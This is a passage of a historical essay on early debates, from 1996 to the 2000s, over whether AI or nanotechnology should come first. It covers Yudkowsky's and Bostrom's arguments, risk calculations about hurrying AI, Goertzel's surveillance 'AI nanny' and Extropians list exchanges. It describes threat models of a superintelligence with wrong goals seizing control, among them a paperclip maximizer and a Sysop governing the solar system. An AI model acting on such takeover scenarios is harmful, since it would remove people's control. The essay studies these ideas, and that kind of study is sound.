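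Most of these fallbacks were ways of getting to AI later. Even the survival stations partly served this purpose, since Yudkowsky argued that if intelligence survived anywhere in the solar system, somebody would eventually write an AI.

A note at the top of the document marks much of it as obsolete after the founding of the Singularity Institute in July 2000. Yudkowsky had come to think that a small private team could write a seed AI with fewer resources, so the open-source project and the new industry might be unnecessary. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder than he expected. His list of obsolete parts doesn't include the race against nanotechnology, and he defended the same order of development the following year.

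### Why the order matters

*The Plan to Singularity* based its case for AI on guesses about dates. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) later made a more careful case, based on how each technology would affect the other. Yudkowsky believed that AI was safer in itself than nanotechnology, but he called this "logically beside the point". He favored AI because success with it would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI.

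A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that humanity must face both technologies, and that nanotechnology has a 40 per cent chance of destroying it and AI a 30 per cent chance. If neither technology affects the other, the chance of surviving both is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42 per cent, whichever comes first. The order matters only if succeeding with one technology makes the other safer. If a safe AI would eliminate the danger from nanotechnology, building AI first raises the chance of survival to 70 per cent, while building nanotechnology first leaves it at 42 per cent.

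Yudkowsky argued that AI was unusual among powerful technologies because its makers could give it a conscience. A Friendly AI employed in nanotechnology could work enthusiastically on defences and refuse to design weapons. A much more powerful one might serve as a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the solar system that would step in whenever anyone tried to harm somebody else. He also thought that an AI able to solve the protein folding problem could order custom DNA and proteins from commercial laboratories and have nanotechnology as soon as they arrived. This was too simple, because AI programs have predicted the shapes of most natural proteins well since 2020, and nobody has used them to make an assembler.

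In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) reached the same conclusion as part of a general policy he named differential technological development. He and Yudkowsky were in contact. In *Re: Keeping AI at bay*, an April 2001 post to the Extropians list, Yudkowsky (2001) put the argument in one sentence and asked whether Bostrom's paper was out yet. So the two men probably didn't arrive at the idea independently, though their papers don't show who had it first.

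Bostrom first considered bans, which he expected to be broken because a profitable technology that needs no rare materials or large factories is very hard to suppress in a world of many independent governments. Some countries might refuse to sign a treaty, and bargaining might make it impossible to bribe them all. An imperfect ban might be enough for some technologies, but with replicators that can survive in the wild, a single breach could end humanity.

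Bostrom doubted that bans would work, but he thought people had more control over the order in which technologies arrive. Speeding up protective technologies requires less of governments than a ban does, because a funder can act without anyone else's permission. Slowing down dangerous ones still requires cooperation, so his doubts about bans also apply to that half of his policy.

The next premise was that superintelligence would help reduce the risk from nanotechnology. It could advise people on policy, and it would speed up nanotechnology research. Bostrom expected a destructive replicator to be much easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, so there would be a period when people could attack but not defend. Faster research would shorten that period. If the defence needed ten more years of human research than the weapon, a superintelligence working a hundred times as fast would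 shrink the gap to about five weeks.

Bostrom thought that nanotechnology, by contrast, would do little to make superintelligence safer. He also assumed that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence sooner or later. The argument needs this assumption because, if people could avoid building superintelligence, they might prefer to live with the risk from nanotechnology alone.

He allowed one main exception, for people who thought it important to reach superintelligence by uploading human minds, perhaps because they trusted a mind that was once human more than one written by programmers. Nanotechnology would make uploading much easier, so for them it might be right to develop nanotechnology first. Yudkowsky had dismissed uploading as forty years away, but his estimate deliberately left out any help from nanotechnology. With the invented numbers above, the exception could never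 apply, because nanotechnology alone would be riskier than AI. With the two risks reversed, at 30 per cent for nanotechnology and 40 per cent for AI, nanotechnology should come first if uploading would cut the AI risk below about 14 per cent.

### Force against the spread of assemblers

Bostrom also considered what people should do if nanotechnology came first anyway. In *Existential Risks*, he imagined that a leading laboratory had just built a fairly general assembler. In this scenario, designs for destructive replicators were perhaps already on the internet, and a reliable defence was much further off. Nearly all the research behind the assembler was public, so other laboratories would soon have their own. Bostrom argued that a rogue state, a hate group or a lone psychopath would eventually build a replicator and release it.

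The only option left would be to stop assemblers from spreading until defences were ready. Bostrom wanted strict temporary limits on what anyone could do with an assembler, and thorough monitoring, rather than a complete ban. If a government refused to join, other countries would first try to persuade it, then threaten or use force. He regarded going ahead without regulation as an act of aggression in itself, since it would put the world at greater risk than "firing off several nuclear missiles in random directions". An attack should be no larger than necessary, and the attackers might owe compensation to the country's people, few of whom would be to blame.

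Bostrom offered this as a last resort and set strict conditions for it, but it still required someone to recognise, before any disaster, that attack would be much easier than defence. Governments would have to start a war based on technical forecasts about a technology whose basic chemistry Drexler and Smalley were still disputing in 2003. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with his view that bans get evaded, since a state able to hide a laboratory from inspectors might also be able to protect it from bombing by keeping its location secret.

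Bostrom did have a remedy for nanotechnology that didn't require AI. In the longer term he wanted an international security system that could prevent arms races, which is close to what Gubrud had proposed in 1997. But he presented these measures as ways of containing the danger, and wrote that superintelligence was especially worth promoting because it could reduce a broad range of threats.

### How much haste the argument allows

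A year later, Bostrom made the case more briefly in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that if people get superintelligence first, they may avoid the risk from nanotechnology and many others, whereas if they get nanotechnology first, they must survive it and then face superintelligence as well. He concluded that to minimize the overall risk, people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

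Those two instructions can conflict, because careful work on an AI's goals takes time, during which somebody else might build an assembler. The same paper contains his example of a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips, so it turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. He also expected any superintelligence to quickly develop molecular manufacturing, along with weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power. Building AI first would therefore put assemblers under a machine's control, and a mistake in that machine's goals could be as deadly as the war its builders had hoped to prevent.

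Neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky calculated how much extra risk from AI would be worth taking to get AI before nanotechnology. Extending the earlier example allows that calculation. Let N be the risk from nanotechnology if it comes first, and let q be the chance that it does if the AI researchers take their time. Let A be the risk from careful AI and R the risk from hurried AI. Suppose that hurried AI always arrives before nanotechnology, and that a safe AI removes the nanotechnology risk.

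With careful work, people survive nanotechnology with probability 1 − qN and then AI with probability 1 − A. With hurried work they face only AI, and survive with probability 1 − R. So hurrying is better only when

1 − R > (1 − qN)(1 − A).

With N = 0.4 and A = 0.3, as before, the results are:

| Chance that nanotechnology comes first (q) | Chance of survival with careful AI | Highest risk worth taking with hurried AI |
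|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 56% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 33% |

If careful AI research is certain to let nanotechnology arrive first, researchers should hurry even if that nearly doubles the risk from AI, from 30 to 58 per cent. If nanotechnology has only a one in ten chance of arriving first, they should accept no more than about 3 extra percentage points of AI risk. So a person could agree with Bostrom about which technology should come first and still think that hurrying is a terrible mistake.

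The answer also depends on how much a safe AI would help. If it removed only half of the nanotechnology risk, the highest tolerable R at q = 1 would fall from 58 to between 47 and 48 per cent. If it removed none, the limit would be 30 per cent. Delaying nanotechnology also lowers q, so Freitas's moratorium on foraging replicators or Bostrom's use of force would give AI researchers more time to be careful, and someone worried mainly about AI would have had a reason to support both.

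### How Yudkowsky came to reject haste

In 2001, Yudkowsky thought hurrying would add little to the risk from AI. He expected even an all-out project to spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it friendly, so a team that cared about safety would lose very little time to one that didn't. In the illustration, this means R was close to A, so even a small chance of losing to nanotechnology was a good reason to hurry.

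He also argued in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that waiting would make matters worse. Faster computers let researchers substitute brute force for insight when building an AI, but not when making it friendly. With slow computers, only very clever people could build an AI, and he hoped such people would also understand the safety problem. Any good programmer might manage it once computers were fast enough, and eventually somebody might do so by accident. He concluded that it would be best to create Friendly AI soon after computers first became powerful enough.

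For similar reasons, Yudkowsky opposed regulation and Bill Joy's proposal to give up the research. He thought Congress would choose rules that sounded strict but didn't work, and that a ban would leave AI to rogue states and fringe groups while computers kept improving. He warned that people who wanted to avoid every existential risk might end up with a worse one. He compared a plan that had a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all risk and a 95 per cent chance of a 90 per cent risk with a plan that accepted a 20 per cent risk. The first plan has about an 86 per cent chance of killing everyone. The arithmetic is right, but it supports moving quickly only if the 20 per cent figure is realistic, and Yudkowsky had no way of measuring it.

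Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in a blog post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, that he changed his mind in late 2002. He looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realized what they would have done if anyone had built them. He compared his plan to building a gun, loading it, putting it to his head and pulling the trigger. He decided that he had to stop and admit that he was not ready to write code.

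In the post, he explains why his earlier arguments had not led him to stop. At first he had accepted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity but believed that the Singularity could not go wrong. He thought that if people survived long enough to create a superintelligence, it would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". On that view, all the danger comes before the Singularity, and delay can only add to it. Later he accepted that somebody would have to make the AI friendly, but he still didn't feel that failure was really possible. He connected this with his childhood. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), another post from the same series, he recalled his father's saying that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. He had quoted the same saying with approval in *The Plan to Singularity*.

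He also stopped comparing himself with competitors. In 2001 he had wanted the final stage of an AI's development to go fast enough that a less careful project couldn't overtake it. He now wrote that he was "not being graded on a curve", because even the best project in the world could kill everyone. He gave up the idea that a good enough argument could justify going ahead without knowing how to make the machine safe.

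In the illustration, this moves R from near A to near 1. If hurried AI has a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone and careful AI has a 30 per cent chance, hurrying makes sense only if nanotechnology is almost certain both to arrive before careful researchers finish and to kill everyone when it does. The product of those two chances, qN, would have to exceed about 93 per cent. Yudkowsky could therefore give up the race without thinking nanotechnology any less dangerous. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, objected that somebody else would probably build a powerful AI before Yudkowsky solved the safety problem. A commenter replied with a similar point to Yudkowsky's: "Outcompeting other risks only becomes relevant when you can provide a better outcome."

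Yudkowsky wrote these posts six years after the event and used them to teach reasoning, so he may have made the change look more sudden than it was. But *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* confirms that he still favored speed in 2001.

### AI as a guardian

Other futurists continued to treat AI as protection against nanotechnology. Kurzweil (2006), an American inventor and author, said in a published talk that defenders need to be more intelligent than whatever they are defending against. He worried about a two-stage attack in which replicators first spread thinly through the biosphere, using one in a thousand trillion of its carbon atoms, and then all multiplied in place at once. He estimated that the second stage would destroy the biosphere in about 90 minutes. That implies about 50 doublings of 108 seconds each, close to the copying time Freitas had assumed, but Kurzweil didn't account for Freitas's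 point about waste heat. The only answer Kurzweil saw was to already have an immune system of defensive machines in place, though he admitted that it would look just like the first stage of an attack as it spread.

Kurzweil thought that intelligent technology could protect people from rogue nanotechnology, just as nanotechnology could protect them from engineered viruses, but he could think of nothing that would protect them from a hostile intelligence greater than their own. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had described the same asymmetry, but Kurzweil didn't conclude in the talk that AI should come first. He recommended spreading openness and democratic values, because he expected people to merge with their machines, and he admitted that this wasn't foolproof.

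In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", proposed a more limited guardian. He agreed that nobody could stop technology from advancing and that ever smaller groups would be able to do ever more damage, but he thought nobody had any idea how to build the Friendly superintelligence that Yudkowsky wanted. He suggested a machine only somewhat more intelligent than people, perhaps by as much as people exceed apes, that would control worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots. Its programmed goals would include preventing technologies that threatened its work and handing over power to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Until then, it would hold back the Singularity while people worked out what kind they wanted.

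In the journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, Goertzel (2012) named nanotechnology, synthetic biology and AI itself as the dangers, so by then nanotechnology was one of several reasons for building the AI nanny. Yudkowsky had wanted AI developed quickly, ahead of nanotechnology, whereas Goertzel wanted a limited AI soon so that people could take their time developing a more powerful one.

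The proposal depends on the modest AI being much easier to make safe. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that programming a safe one would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI. Goertzel had already rejected the stronger objection that his machine would be harder to build than a Friendly AI. He argued that a machine that is not allowed to change itself radically avoids the hardest problem, keeping its goals intact through such changes. This is a real advantage, but the builders would still have to state the goals correctly the first time, for a machine with power over the whole world. Goertzel admitted that he had no perfect solution to that problem.

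### AI as the remedy for nanotechnology

The specialists on nanotechnology were a separate group in the remedies they proposed. Freitas's infrared satellites and Gubrud's treaties would do nothing about a superintelligence with the wrong goals. Bostrom supported some measures of this kind, but he and Yudkowsky put more hope in AI. Part of the reason may be that many people on the mailing lists had little faith in such measures. In *Re: Major Technologies*, a January 1999 post to the Extropians list, one contributor called active shields "a pipe dream" that would always lose to military replicators.

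This affected what people chose to work on. In *Re: Paradox*, Yudkowsky (2001) recalled thinking as a child that he might work on nanotechnology. He became an AI researcher, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* he explained that the Singularity Institute had started an AI project because its members wanted Friendly AI to arrive before other technologies. Donors who feared nanowar could therefore give to an AI charity and believe they were helping to reduce that risk.

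The argument didn't work in reverse, since fear of AI gave nobody much reason to build assemblers, apart from the few who hoped for uploading. These authors still thought nanotechnology could kill people in its own way, but they no longer had a main remedy specific to it. Once Yudkowsky decided that AI researchers must not hurry, whatever the competition, the threat of nanotechnology also no longer made much difference to what he thought they should do.

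## Mailing-list archives from 1996 to the early 2000s

Yudkowsky and Bostrom wrote their strategy papers to persuade, but on the Extropians mailing list Yudkowsky tried out the same ideas in conversation, and other members often objected within hours. The archive therefore records what people outside the small group of published authors thought, and it dates changes in Yudkowsky's views to within a few months. It holds about 130,000 messages, written by some 2,000 people over about eight years, according to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a post on the forum LessWrong about a tool for browsing the archive.

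### From grey goo to nanowar

Yudkowsky did not sound afraid of nanotechnology in 1996. In his November message about the *Fortune* interview, he assumed that the human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, that computers of the day managed 10¹², and that their speed doubled every eighteen months. Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings, or 25 years. After that, computers would do the research themselves, and each doubling would take half as long as the one before. Eighteen months plus nine plus four and a half, and so on, adds up to three years, which gave him a Singularity in about 2025. He admitted that the argument was implausible as it stood. But he expected the era of merely human intelligence to end before nanotechnology became familiar, which would leave no time for nanotechnology to become a threat.

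By January 1999 he had reversed the order. In a thread called "Major Technologies", he described nanotechnology as a wild card whose first uses would be entirely destructive. He thought researchers at Zyvex or Foresight would naively release what they knew, and somebody would reduce the Earth to grey goo. The other likely way for everyone to die, in his view, was a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology. Billy Brown, another member, assured Yudkowsky that the people at Foresight had thought hard about how to avoid goo. Brown also thought that a nuclear war would set industry back to its pre-Second World War level for a couple of decades, but that a Singularity would still follow.

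In his reply to Brown, Yudkowsky called active shields "a pipe dream". He said they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but "military red goo will win every single time". He called Gubrud's paper the only halfway sane analysis he had seen. He also doubted that humanity would do better on a second attempt after a nuclear war. He guessed that it would quickly regain the ability to make nanotechnology, and that survivors who had come to hate technology would hinder intelligence enhancement more than weapons building.

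Brown had assumed they were discussing an accident. The next morning he told Yudkowsky that military use was another matter and set out two scenarios, which differed in when people would automate engineering design. If they automated it long before building the first assembler, the first country to make weapons with nanotechnology would have a lead of a few weeks, long enough to dominate the world. Brown doubted it would act decisively, so he expected a short arms race and then a war that only some of the winning side's soldiers and leaders would survive. If automated design and primitive nanotechnology arrived together, governments would have time to adjust. Yudkowsky thought Brown had the outcomes the wrong way round. He expected primitive nanotechnology to lead to wars with half-developed weapons, but thought a country that suddenly had mature nanotechnology could take over the world with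 little trouble. They disagreed mainly about politics, particularly whether a country with an overwhelming lead would use it.

Other members argued about whether goo could defeat a defending force. Spike Jones described the most dangerous kind as a replicator with a three-line program: eat, make copies, start again. Brown replied that against equally advanced military machines, such replicators would be like a mob with rifles, and that an army would sterilize the area with energy weapons and send in nanobots to destroy whatever remained. He also argued that goo would have to live on organic matter and sunlight, so it couldn't grow much faster than ordinary microbes, while defenders could build their machines in factories that ran on grid electricity.

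Eugene Leitl (1999) was not convinced. He pointed out that sunlight supplies up to a kilowatt per square metre over a very large area, and that Brown had left out reconnaissance, planning, transport and deployment, all of which the defenders would have to manage while the goo evolved. He also called people who didn't believe in the danger "really scary" and wanted a "nano-CERT", modelled on the teams that respond to attacks on computers. Brown (1999) replied that his opinions rested on engineering and military science, and that they probably had different machines in mind. That was likely true, and neither had numbers good enough to settle the matter. Freitas published his calculations the following year.

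In August, Yudkowsky wrote that he was worried about deliberately developed weapons, not goo. On 27 November 1999, he told Jones, "I'm not worried about grey goo", because any half-sane designer could build systems that weren't vulnerable to it. He feared nanowar instead. He had been reading about the origins of the First World War and the rise of the Third Reich, and had become convinced that governments would develop the weapons and then use them.

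His view changed less than the quotations suggest. In January he already thought that shields might cope with malfunctioning machines and that military replicators were the greater problem. But he did stop predicting that careless researchers would end the world, and he did so several years before Phoenix and Drexler argued in print that accidental goo was unlikely.

### A 30 per cent chance of survival

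On 25 March 1999, in a thread about his plans for AI, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". He gave two dates for each technology. He called his own AI project "Elisson".

| | Earliest date | Most realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| Nanowar | 2003 | Before 2015 |
| Seed AI | 2006 (Elisson) | 2020 |

The war comes first on either set of dates. The 30 per cent estimate, however, is the overall chance of survival. A recent post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, reprints the passage and describes it as a forecast of a "70%+ chance of human extinction from nanotechnology". That description attributes the risk from every possible disaster, including a hostile AI, to nanotechnology.

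An exchange that October shows how much difference this makes. Xiaoguang Li, a list member, thought it more than 99 per cent likely that people would mean nothing to a "Power", the list's word for a superintelligence. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know, but that he wouldn't put humanity's chances below 10 per cent or above 60. If people have at most a 60 per cent chance of surviving a Singularity, then his earlier overall estimate of 30 per cent requires at least a 50 per cent chance of reaching one. Nanowar and everything else that might happen first would then account for at most 50 of the 70 percentage points of risk. The two statements are seven months apart, and he had added "probably less" to the first, so nobody can recover his figure for nanotechnology, if he had one.

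The most persistent critic of the forecast was a member who signed himself den Otter. He told Yudkowsky that if war was coming, the sensible response was to leave. He wanted a spacecraft or a Mars colony that could support people for at least ten years while they kept working on uploading. He also thought Yudkowsky had ranked the dangers wrongly. He called nanotechnology "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", while a Power would be as far above people as a god is above monkeys. He argued that any Power other than oneself was an unacceptable threat, whether it had started as a program or as a person. A rational person would therefore delay the Singularity, almost whatever the consequences, until he could become the first Power himself.

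Yudkowsky replied that the Mars plan had effectively no chance of working. He argued that if everyone reasoned like den Otter, they would all sabotage one another, and each would have at best a one in a hundred chance of winning. Given a choice between a Power and "ravenous goo", Yudkowsky preferred the Power, since it might be benevolent and the goo certainly wouldn't be. This is a good reply to somebody who must choose between the two, but den Otter thought he had a third option, at least for a few years.

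Lyle Burkhead, who ran a sceptical website called Geniebusters, told them both that they were as out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. Yudkowsky agreed with him about Mars but defended his own forecast. He asked why anyone who accepted a 1 per cent chance of the Earth's destruction should rule out 70 or 95 per cent, since no "mysterious protective field" prevents people from dying of their own mistakes. This argument shows that a high probability is possible but gives no reason to think it is correct.

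The dispute with den Otter continued through the summer. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, estimated how soon various inventions would follow if nanotechnology arrived:

| Invention | Time after nanotechnology |
|---|---|
| Replicators for military attack | 3 months |
| Spaceships | 6 months |
| Active shields against grey goo | 1 year |
| A working colony on the Moon | 2 years |
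| Uploading | 4 years |

He thought shields against military replicators would never arrive. On this timetable, anyone hoping to escape would have to survive the 21 months between the first attack replicators and the first lunar colony. He expected the American government to confiscate the technology from Zyvex, or whoever else invented it, and thought this would lead to either a dictatorship or a war.

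Yudkowsky had dated uploading to 2040 and cited a paper by Ralph Merkle, but den Otter had read the paper and could not find that date in it. Merkle had written that researchers could map the structure of a human brain with about a billion dollars and the technology of ten to twenty years later. Yudkowsky conceded that he might have the wrong source but still seemed to recall an estimate of 2040 from somewhere. The same date appears in *The Plan to Singularity* as part of the case for choosing AI over uploading.

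Den Otter also asked why someone who expected nanotechnology to destroy the world would do nothing to stop it. Yudkowsky answered that he could influence only the people he knew, who were probably the best people to have nanotechnology, and that a "deathmatch among transhumanists" would help nobody. He then wondered whether he was making the same mistake about AI that he accused Zyvex of making about weapons. "Maybe I don't worry enough," he wrote about the abuse of AI. More than three years later, he decided that he hadn't worried enough.

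In January 2000, den Otter proposed that, without hard data, people should assume a 50 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction. Yudkowsky replied, "That's good enough for me!" He accepted those odds because he believed that without Powers, a nanowar would kill everyone anyway. Someone who gave humanity a 60 per cent chance of surviving nanotechnology without AI's help, and who could delay AI indefinitely, would have had good reason to refuse the same bet.

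### Whether nanotechnology could come first at all

On 11 July 2000, Dan Fabulich questioned Yudkowsky and den Otter's shared assumption that nanotechnology and AI were in a race. In *No nanotech before AI* (Fabulich, 2000), he argued that there was no race, because nobody could do much with nanotechnology until they had AI.

Fabulich compared nanotechnology with ordinary construction. People have machines that can lift steel and pour concrete, but they can't drop a pile of materials on a site and tell robots to build a skyscraper from the blueprints. They also have no robots that can build other robots. He had once expected the first assembler to set off a boom in designs for things to make with it, but now thought it would leave engineers in the same position as builders, with a good tool and no way to automate its use. He thought solving that problem might take more than a century of gradual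 progress in robotics, though a superhuman AI could do it quickly. Uploading would have to wait for AI too, because taking a brain apart would need advanced nanotechnology. Anyone who hoped to reach immortality before AI arrived would fail, he argued, because "you have to use AI to cross the finish line". He also no longer saw any reason to worry about nanotechnology arriving before AI.

Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He suggested that for anything more complicated than plain diamond, teams of engineers might have to assemble each object carefully, watching for errors. The materials might cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram at first, with the price falling tenfold each year. At that rate, a material that started at a million dollars a gram would take nine years to reach a dollar a kilogram, so the economy would have time to adapt. But a country could do a lot of harm before anyone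 automated everything. Plain diamond would already make better fighter jets, and cheap ways of separating isotopes would soon follow and lead to mass-produced nuclear weapons. He worried most about whether nanotechnology would destabilize relations between armed states, and whether AI researchers could get the new computers or the military would classify them.

Robert Bradbury, who wrote often on nanotechnology, disputed the military half of this. He asked Yudkowsky what difference diamond fighters would make when American jets were already better than anyone else's and diamond missiles could shoot the new ones down. He argued that a country that could separate isotopes would still need uranium, which inspectors and satellites might notice. He also thought the United States was two to ten years ahead of other countries and saw no sign that this would change. Gubrud had expected several countries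 to develop nanotechnology at about the same time, and much of his case for an arms race depended on that. Bradbury also said a nanocomputer couldn't sell for much more than ordinary computers with the same total power, which casts doubt on the price of a million dollars a gram.

Bradbury disagreed with Fabulich as well. Bradbury (2000), in *No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, compared nanotechnology with chip-making, where engineers combine tested parts from a library and software checks the result. He argued that with a large library of molecular gears, pumps and motors, and a compiler to turn designs into instructions, engineers could make rapid progress without a thinking machine. Biologists, he added, were already learning to use the cell's own toolkit with very little AI. He wanted something like AI only for checking designs, to catch people who hid dangerous parts inside harmless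 products and planned to extract them later.

Some of the disagreement was over what "nanotechnology" meant. The economist Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky that the view that nanotechnology would develop gradually was already popular among researchers around the National Science Foundation. Hanson meant factories with atomic precision, which people would still have to learn to use. John Clark meant a machine that could make almost anything, anywhere, for almost nothing. He was happy to call it a Santa Claus machine, and said it was also a doomsday machine. Chris Hibbert pointed out in reply to Clark that a machine that builds a bridge on request would have to determine where to put it and how deep to sink its supports, which takes a kind of intelligence nobody had claimed assemblers would need. Clark's version of nanotechnology is far more frightening than Hanson's largely because it already includes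 something close to AI.

AI has since advanced a great deal, while nobody has built an assembler. Fabulich was right about the order, but this doesn't prove his reason for it. Slow progress in chemistry would produce the same order even if assemblers could work without AI.

### Nanotechnology as a tool for building AI

Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology as a weapon but also wanted the computers it would produce. In March 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) wished a correspondent luck in preventing nanowar, warned that "in the long run, the task is hopeless", and suggested three goals for policy. They were to hold off the war for at least a couple of years after the invention of nanocomputers, to speed up nanocomputers as much as possible, and to get them to four AI researchers, including himself. He asked for at least 10¹⁷ operations a second. With 10²¹, the speed that transhumanists expected from molecular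 manufacturing, he would have a hundred times human capacity running at a hundred times human speed. With 10²⁴, he could let a population of programs evolve.

By January 2001 he considered the same computers a danger. John Marlow had written to the list that nanotechnology was by far the biggest risk he could see, with an AI cleverer than people perhaps a close second. He nevertheless wanted nanotechnology, because its benefits were nearly limitless, and opposed AI, which he thought offered only certain disaster. Yudkowsky replied with the warning about brute-force AI that he also gave in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, and wrote out humanity's chance of survival as a product:

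P(survival) = P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(its first builders succeed).

This formula leaves out the possibility that people survive nanotechnology unaided. He saw no way of developing it that didn't end in a short war, so he counted the danger only as a deadline for AI. If each of the three factors were about two thirds, the product would be about 30 per cent, and nanotechnology would come first only one time in three.

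The SL4 list is limited evidence of whether nanotechnology then shrank to a step on the way to AI, because SL4 was a selective forum. Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said it usually preferred advanced topics to going over the basics again. If people there rarely discussed goo, that may reflect the moderators' rules more than the members' fears. SL4 also shared members and messages with the Extropians list. In October 2000 Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, forwarded to the Extropians a message that Goertzel had sent to SL4 the night before. Atkins argued that his opponent should worry less about the institute than about researchers who planned to evolve an AI or were just waiting for faster processors.

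On the Extropians list, at least, nanotechnology remained a danger in its own right. In September 2001, Bradbury suggested to Yudkowsky that the plan for a Sysop might be flawed because someone outside its reach could still invent a mindless replicator. Two months later, in a discussion of Hiroshima, Yudkowsky wrote that the United States, by using the atomic bomb as soon as it had one, had set a bad precedent for whichever country first acquired military nanotechnology. In that passage he grouped nanotechnological war with nuclear and biological war.

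### What the archives leave out

Yudkowsky takes part in nearly all of these exchanges. He wrote a great deal and later became famous, so anyone who searches the archive for early worries about AI or nanotechnology will probably start with his name. Searching also favours striking messages, because a prediction that everyone will die is easy to find and quote, while readers who were unmoved and didn't reply left no record.

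Most of the list's messages were about other things. The *Extropians* subject index for August 2000 lists 1,633 messages on topics such as soy, gun laws, copyright, cloning and new planets. About ten subject lines mention nanotechnology, several of them for news items, and none mentions grey goo or nanowar. But subject lines are a poor guide to what people discussed. Yudkowsky gave his forecast of nanowar under the heading "Yudkowsky's AI (again)" and dismissed grey goo in a thread about custom molecules. The dates in the index run from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because some senders' clocks were wrong.

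The record also has gaps. By one longtime member's account, about a year and a half separates the end of a widely used archive of the old list from the start of the archive of its successor. Some documents survive only because someone kept a copy. Dan Clemmensen thought he had lost his 1996 paper "Paths to the Singularity" until Broderick (2002) posted his own copy to SL4 in *Paths to the Singularity*. Other material was selected by an editor. *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998) contains posts Hanson chose from a two-week debate in September 1998. His selection makes the argument easier to follow but leaves out whatever he thought unimportant.

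The absence of private conversation from the archives is a bigger loss. The Foresight Institute (2000) reported in June that Josh Hall, one of its Senior Associates, had thanked people at its "Confronting Singularity" gathering for discussing a draft of his paper on ethics for machines, which Drexler strongly recommended. *Nanotech and AI*, a later article on the institute's website, says that people at its meetings had been debating since its first conference, twenty years earlier, whether nanotechnology or AI would come first. The nanotechnology specialists were discussing AI in person, so someone who read only the public messages could easily underestimate their interest in it.

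### How often people discussed one danger without the other

People on the Extropians list could discuss the dangers of nanotechnology without bringing in AI. Leitl and Brown, for example, argued about the energy supply of goo. In May 2000, in a message about Freitas's paper, a member signing as Charlie expected most outbreaks to begin as accidents in experiments. He worried more about groups like Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, because they would hide their replicators and make them more efficient. In May 2002, Lee Corbin posted Freitas's recommendations for monitoring the environment and designing defensive nanorobots.

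Members also made arguments about AI risk that didn't depend on nanotechnology. In the autumn of 2000, under the heading "Eugene's nuclear threat", they argued about what anyone could do to stop a dangerous AI project. Yudkowsky wrote that coercion would only make matters worse, and that all he could do was write up what he knew about Friendly AI and try to build the first one. In October, he wrote that before people could trust such an AI, it would have to give friendly answers in cases its programmers hadn't specified, and remain friendly through at least one change that it made to its own philosophy or design without help.

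Nobody appears to have published a count of how common such messages were. The LessWrong browsing tool tags messages by keyword, but the same keyword can appear in messages from people who fear nanotechnology and people who hope it will revive those frozen after death. A useful count would therefore require people to read the messages. If one message in a hundred discussed either danger, a random sample of a thousand would contain only about ten relevant ones. Researchers could instead search for a broad list of terms, including "red goo" and "nanowar", draw a sample from each year's results, and have two readers independently mark each message as concerned with nanotechnology, AI or both. They would also need to count authors, so that Yudkowsky's messages didn't dominate the count, and to read whole threads, because replies often leave out what earlier messages covered.

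Counting authors also matters because someone who left AI out of one message may have worried about it in another. Brown discussed goo as a purely military problem, but of his scenarios for the future, he bet on the one he called a hard takeoff to Singularity. The Eugene of the nuclear threat was probably Leitl, and if so, the list's most insistent believer in goo was also alarmed by AI. Marlow feared both technologies but wanted only one of them. Den Otter thought nanotechnology was the lesser danger, but he still wanted to be off the planet when the war began. Fabulich comes closest to fearing AI alone, since he expected nanotechnology to be slow without it. But he pictured an AI that people had armed with nanotechnology, and he advised getting into a rocket and flying as far away as possible.

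## Organisations, shared members and money

The organisations show who was ready to spend money and years of work on each danger, beyond discussing it in the archives. Foresight and the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology worked on molecular manufacturing, the Singularity Institute on AI, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on existential risks of all kinds.

| Organisation | Founders | Main work | What became of it |
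|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute, 1986 | Drexler and Peterson | Conferences, prizes and guidelines on nanotechnology | Still active; now mostly funds AI projects |
| Singularity Institute, 2000 | Yudkowsky, Atkins and Stoeckel | Research on Friendly AI | Still active, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2002 | Phoenix and Treder | Papers and scenarios on molecular manufacturing | Faded out at some point after 2008 |
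| Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 | Bostrom | Research on existential risks of all kinds | Closed in April 2024 |

### Foresight's move to AI

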